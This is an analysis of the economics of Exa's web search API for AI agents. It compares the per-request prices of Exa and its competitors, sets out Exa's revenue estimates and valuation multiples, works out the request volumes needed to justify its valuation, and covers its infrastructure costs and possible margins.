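Exa's revenue would stay flat if its requests grew tenfold but its price per request fell to a tenth. In autumn 2026, Exa was earning about $4.17 per 1,000 requests. At that price, it would need a little over twice its present volume to bring in $220 million a year, a tenth of its $2.2 billion valuation. At $1 per 1,000, which Parallel now charges for its faster searches, Exa would need about nine times its present volume.

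### What providers charge

The prices below for Exa and Parallel come from the companies' own pages in November 2026, and Brave's come from its *Getting started*. The Tavily and Perplexity prices are from June and come from Syftly's *Cheapest web search API*.

| Product | Price per 1,000 requests | What a request includes |
|---|---|---|
| Exa Lite | $4 | Up to 10 results with stored page text or highlights |
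| Exa Auto | $7 | Up to 10 results with page text and highlights |
| Exa Deep | $12 | A search in several steps, with citations |
| Parallel Turbo and Fast | $1 | 10 results with excerpts |
| Parallel Basic and Advanced | $5 | 10 results with excerpts |
| Parallel Decisions | $1 | Answers to as many as 100 yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions |
| Brave Search | $5 | Web, news and image results, with text prepared for models |
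| Perplexity | $5 | Ranked results without a written answer |
| Tavily (basic) | $8 | Short extracts from the pages it finds |

Sacra reports that Tavily's advanced search uses two credits instead of one, so it presumably costs $16. The table leaves out Firecrawl, for which Artificial Analysis gives a cost per task instead of per search. Tasks cost about 40% less with Firecrawl than with Exa's standard search.

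Exa and Parallel both charge a tenth of a cent for each result beyond the tenth, so their prices are proportionally closer for longer lists. Ten results cost seven times as much from Exa Auto as from Parallel Fast, but 20 results cost 1.7 cents from Exa Auto and 1.1 cents from Parallel Fast. A search that returns 100 results costs 9.7 cents with Exa Auto, so customers who value Exa's long lists pay it far more per request.

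Parallel's Decisions product is a different kind of competitor because one cheap request can replace several searches and the model that reads the results. In one test, Parallel sorted 500 sales enquiries by looking up facts about each company, for about 50 cents in total. If products like this spread, agents could use the web more while sending fewer searches.

### How prices have changed

In 2025 Exa's searches started at $5 per 1,000, according to Sacra, without the text of the pages. On 3 March 2026 Exa began including the text of ten pages with each search and set the price at $7 per 1,000 searches (Exa, 2026). If page text cost $1 per 1,000 pages before March, as it does now, 1,000 searches with the text of all ten results had cost about $15. The new price was about half that, but it was $2 more for customers who wanted only links.

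Exa also cut the price of Deep by 20% in March. In October it introduced Lite, which Exa says never fetches a page live. A customer who moves from Auto to Lite pays 43% less per request, so Exa needs 75% more requests to earn the same amount.

Parallel has cut its prices further. In late May its price list showed a charge of $5 per 1,000 searches. On 13 July it launched Turbo at $1 per 1,000, and Parallel (2026) said that it wanted to bring the cost of search "closer to zero". The Fast version followed in August at the same price. Since July Parallel has also given each eligible customer $5 of free credit a month, enough for 5,000 searches at that price. A Parallel customer story published three days before Turbo's launch says that the company Nooks cut its search costs by 70.5% by switching to Parallel.

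Brave's prices have changed less. It charged $3, $5 or $9 in May 2025, depending on the use, and switched to a single price of $5 in February 2026. Serper, which sells Google's results without the page text, charges between $0.30 and $1, according to Parallel (2026). So the price of a standard search has stayed between about $5 and $8, and most of the price competition has come from new, cheaper versions.

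A cheap search product can perform nearly as well as an expensive one. Parallel Fast scored 73 in Artificial Analysis's comparison, one point below Exa Auto, which costs seven times as much, though Exa 3.0 may have widened Exa's lead. Parallel's two $1 products also differ in performance. In the company's own September test, Fast scored 44% on BrowseComp and Turbo scored 32%.

Cheaper models make customers more sensitive to the price of search. Sutter notes that the tokens an agent reads often cost more than its searches, but Parallel (2026) argues that search now makes up most of the cost in many uses because models have become cheap. At a hypothetical model price of 20 cents per million tokens, reading 4,000 tokens of results costs 0.08 cents, while the Exa Auto search costs 0.7 cents, about 90% of the total. Companies that use cheap models without built-in search are a promising market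 for Exa, but they also have the strongest reason to look for a cheaper search provider.

Lower prices bring in more searches, but only up to a limit for each customer. Ecosia sends Exa only 30% to 40% of its searches, partly because it pays for each one. If a lower price persuaded Ecosia to send all of them, its volume would roughly triple. Exa would therefore earn less from Ecosia after any price cut of more than about two-thirds.

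### Exa's revenue and what investors paid for it

Sacra estimates that Exa's annualised revenue was $1.9 million at the end of 2024, $10 million in September 2025, $14 million at the end of 2025 and $100 million in September 2026. According to Faisal, Bryk said in October that it had passed $100 million, so Sacra's last estimate may repeat the company's figure.

These estimates imply very uneven growth. From September to December 2025, revenue rose at a pace that would nearly quadruple it in a year. Over the next nine months, it rose sevenfold. If it grew at a steady rate over those nine months, about 24% a month, it was roughly $39 million when Exa announced its raise in May.

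The table divides each price by revenue. It includes Modal, which rents out computing power for AI, as a comparison from outside search. Modal raised money in October at a valuation of $15.75 billion (Stanciuc, 2026, *Modal raises $750M at $15.75bn valuation as run rate tops $1bn*).

| Deal | Price | Revenue used | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exa, September 2025 | $700 million | $10 million, same month | 70 |
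| Exa, May 2026 | $2.2 billion | $14 million, end of 2025 | 157 |
| Exa, May 2026 | $2.2 billion | About $39 million, interpolated to May | 57 |
| Exa, May 2026 | $2.2 billion | $100 million, September 2026 | 22 |
| Tavily, sold February 2026 | $275 million | About $2.8 million, whole of 2025 | 98 |
| Modal, October 2026 | $15.75 billion | Over $1 billion | Under 16 |
| Exa, reported talks, November 2026 | About $7 billion | $100 million, September 2026 | 70 |

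The multiple of 57 is probably closest to what Exa's investors thought they were paying in May. They presumably saw monthly accounts, so they had no reason to use December's revenue, and they couldn't yet know September's. But if most of the growth came over the summer, May's revenue was lower than $39 million and the multiple was higher than 57.

Sacra's multiple of 98 for Tavily isn't directly comparable, because it uses revenue for all of 2025. A fast-growing company earns much more in December than in January, so using a full year's revenue raises the multiple. Sacra's estimates suggest that Exa's 2025 revenue was between $6 million and $7 million. On that basis, Exa's May valuation was more than 300 times revenue, about three times Tavily's multiple. Exa's investors could see three more months of growth than Nebius could, which explains part of the difference.

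In November, Newcomer reported a funding round that would value Exa at $7 billion. Menlo Ventures was set to lead it, but the amount Exa would raise isn't known. No one had announced by 5 December that the round had closed, so $2.2 billion remained Exa's last confirmed valuation.

If it closes at that price, Exa's valuation and revenue will both have risen tenfold since September 2025, leaving the valuation at 70 times revenue. That multiple is much harder to justify for a larger company. Exa had to add $90 million of annual revenue to grow tenfold from $10 million, and would have to add $900 million to do so again.

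### How much Exa would have to sell

High multiples usually fall as growth slows. If investors paid only ten times revenue, Exa would need $220 million of revenue to support a $2.2 billion valuation and $700 million to support a $7 billion valuation. Ten times revenue is still a generous multiple, because if Exa kept a fifth of its revenue as profit, investors would be paying 50 times profit.

The first of these would only preserve the May investors' money. They would need a valuation of about $6.6 billion to triple it, and more if Exa issued new shares.

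The number of requests needed to earn this revenue depends on the average price. Exa's $100 million divided by 24 billion requests a year gives $4.17 per 1,000 requests. The table also shows prices of $1, which Parallel charges, and 4 cents, for reasons explained below.

| Average price per 1,000 requests | Requests a month for $220 million a year | Requests a month for $700 million a year |
|---|---|---|
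| $4.17 | 4.4 billion | 14 billion |
| $1 | 18 billion | 58 billion |
| $0.04 | 460 billion | 1.5 trillion |

If Exa's requests keep growing tenfold a year from 2 billion a month in October and the average price holds, its annualized revenue will reach $220 million in about four months. If requests only double each year, it will take about 14 months. The price matters much more when growth is slow. If the average price fell to $1 per thousand requests over the next year, tenfold growth would still lift annualized revenue to about $240 million, but if requests only doubled, it would fall to $48 million.

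The average of $4.17 is well below the $7 list price for Auto, but that doesn't prove Exa gives large discounts. Exa counts page fetches as requests, and they cost $1 per 1,000 pages. If half its requests were Auto searches and half were single-page fetches, the average would be $4 with no discount. Free use lowers the average too, since every free account gets $10 of credit a month, enough for 2,500 Lite searches. Exa also offers volume discounts to its largest customers.

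Ecosia seems to have paid far more than the average. Its payments work out at about $20 per 1,000 summaries, and its manager told Asplund that the price was "super competitive". Exa now lists written answers at $5 per 1,000. Ecosia had a custom service, and the interview's figures are approximate, but they suggest that the price of this kind of work has fallen a lot.

Exa could reach $220 million a year with far fewer requests if it sold more finished research. Its Agent product charges between 1.2 cents and $1 for a run at a fixed level of effort. A $1 run brings in as much revenue as 143 Auto searches, so about 600,000 $1 runs a day would be enough without any ordinary searches.

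Exa's current prices are incompatible with Bryk's forecast that language models will run 1,000 times as many searches as Google does today. That would be at least 5 quadrillion searches a year. At $4 per 1,000 searches, they would cost $20 trillion, more than half of what the American economy produces in a year. Even at $1, they would cost $5 trillion.

If customers paid $200 billion a year for all those searches, the price would be 4 cents per 1,000, a hundredth of what Exa charges for Lite. Exa would need only about 0.1% of the market to earn $220 million, but it would have to run roughly 175,000 searches a second. It is already planning for hundreds of thousands a second, so its plans are consistent with much lower prices. To make money, it would still have to keep its costs below 4 cents per 1,000 searches.

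### What it costs to run a search

The conference organiser AI Engineer says in its profile *Will Bryk* that Bryk's first idea for a search engine was to have a language model check every page on the web against each query. If the model read 1,000 tokens from each of 100 billion pages, at 10 cents per million tokens, one query would cost $10 million. Exa avoids this cost by using embeddings, which it computes for each page in advance and reuses in every later search. Latent Space, a newsletter about AI engineering, describes Exa's costs as heavy computing up front, then a smaller cost per query that rises with the query's difficulty.

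The advance work starts with crawling. Exa has to crawl more pages than it serves, and it trains models to reject the poor ones, so it pays to process pages that no customer will see. It has also been adding content without charging more. Exa says that transcripts of 3.2 million podcast episodes and its listings of local businesses come at no extra cost. Sacra lists payments for data among Exa's main expenses but doesn't say how large they are.

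Searching text quickly is more expensive than storing it. Suppose each page has 10 kilobytes of text and an embedding of 1,000 one-byte numbers. The text of 100 billion pages would fill 1,000 terabytes, most of which can sit on ordinary disks. The embeddings would fill only 100 terabytes, but an engine that answers in a fraction of a second has to keep many of them in fast memory, which costs far more. As traffic grows, Exa also needs several copies so that more machines can search at once.

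Exa's training chips cost little relative to its revenue. Latent Space puts the price of Exa's 144 Nvidia H200s at $5 million. Exa's job advertisement *Software Engineer, Infrastructure* mentions a $20 million cluster and processing jobs that run on tens of thousands of machines. Spread over four years, $20 million comes to $5 million a year, or 5% of Exa's annualised revenue. The machines that run the processing jobs and answer searches cost extra.

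Exa's plans for the $250 million it raised in May give a rough idea of what those machines cost. If all the money bought capacity for 100,000 searches a second, the low end of Exa's target, and the machines lasted four years, they would cost about 2 cents per 1,000 searches when fully used and 20 cents at a tenth of capacity.

The true figure could be several times higher, because Exa may need more than $250 million to build that much capacity and the estimate leaves out electricity, crawling and staff. But 20 cents is far below $4.17. If Parallel's costs are similar, it may well be making money at $1, and Exa could match that price if it had to.

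Unused machines are the bigger risk. If Exa bought all that capacity now, the machines would cost about $2.60 per 1,000 requests at October's volume. Even if it buys in stages, it will need spare capacity, because one agent's investigation can trigger dozens of searches at once, and companies that use search to train models send sudden bursts of traffic.

Search is also getting cheaper to run. According to the title of its 1 December post, Parallel (2026) used Nvidia's software to handle 2.7 times as many searches. If it used the same number of machines, its cost per search for that step fell by 63%. Exa can use similar software, but its other competitors can too, so customers may end up with much of the saving.

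### What is known about margins

Exa hasn't published its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service. Sacra gives no figure either.

As search companies grow, those with their own index have very different margins from those that buy results. According to Sacra, Tavily has no index of its own and pays other companies for data. If it bought searches from Brave at the $5 list price and sold them for $8, it would keep $3, or 38%, at any volume. Exa's crawling costs much the same whether it sells 2 billion requests a month or 4 billion, so its margin should rise with volume if its price holds. This is a good reason for investors to pay a higher multiple for Exa than Nebius paid for Tavily.

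The value of $220 million in revenue depends on how much remains after direct costs. At a 75% gross margin, Exa would have $165 million a year for research, sales, staff and profit. At 30%, it would have $66 million, and a valuation of ten times revenue would be hard to defend.

The more expensive products may have lower margins than plain search, because Exa must run language models to produce the answers. Some agent runs also buy data from outside companies such as Similarweb, which measures web traffic, and Exa bills its customers for those purchases on top of its own fee. If Exa counts the full amount as revenue, part of its $100 million goes to those suppliers.
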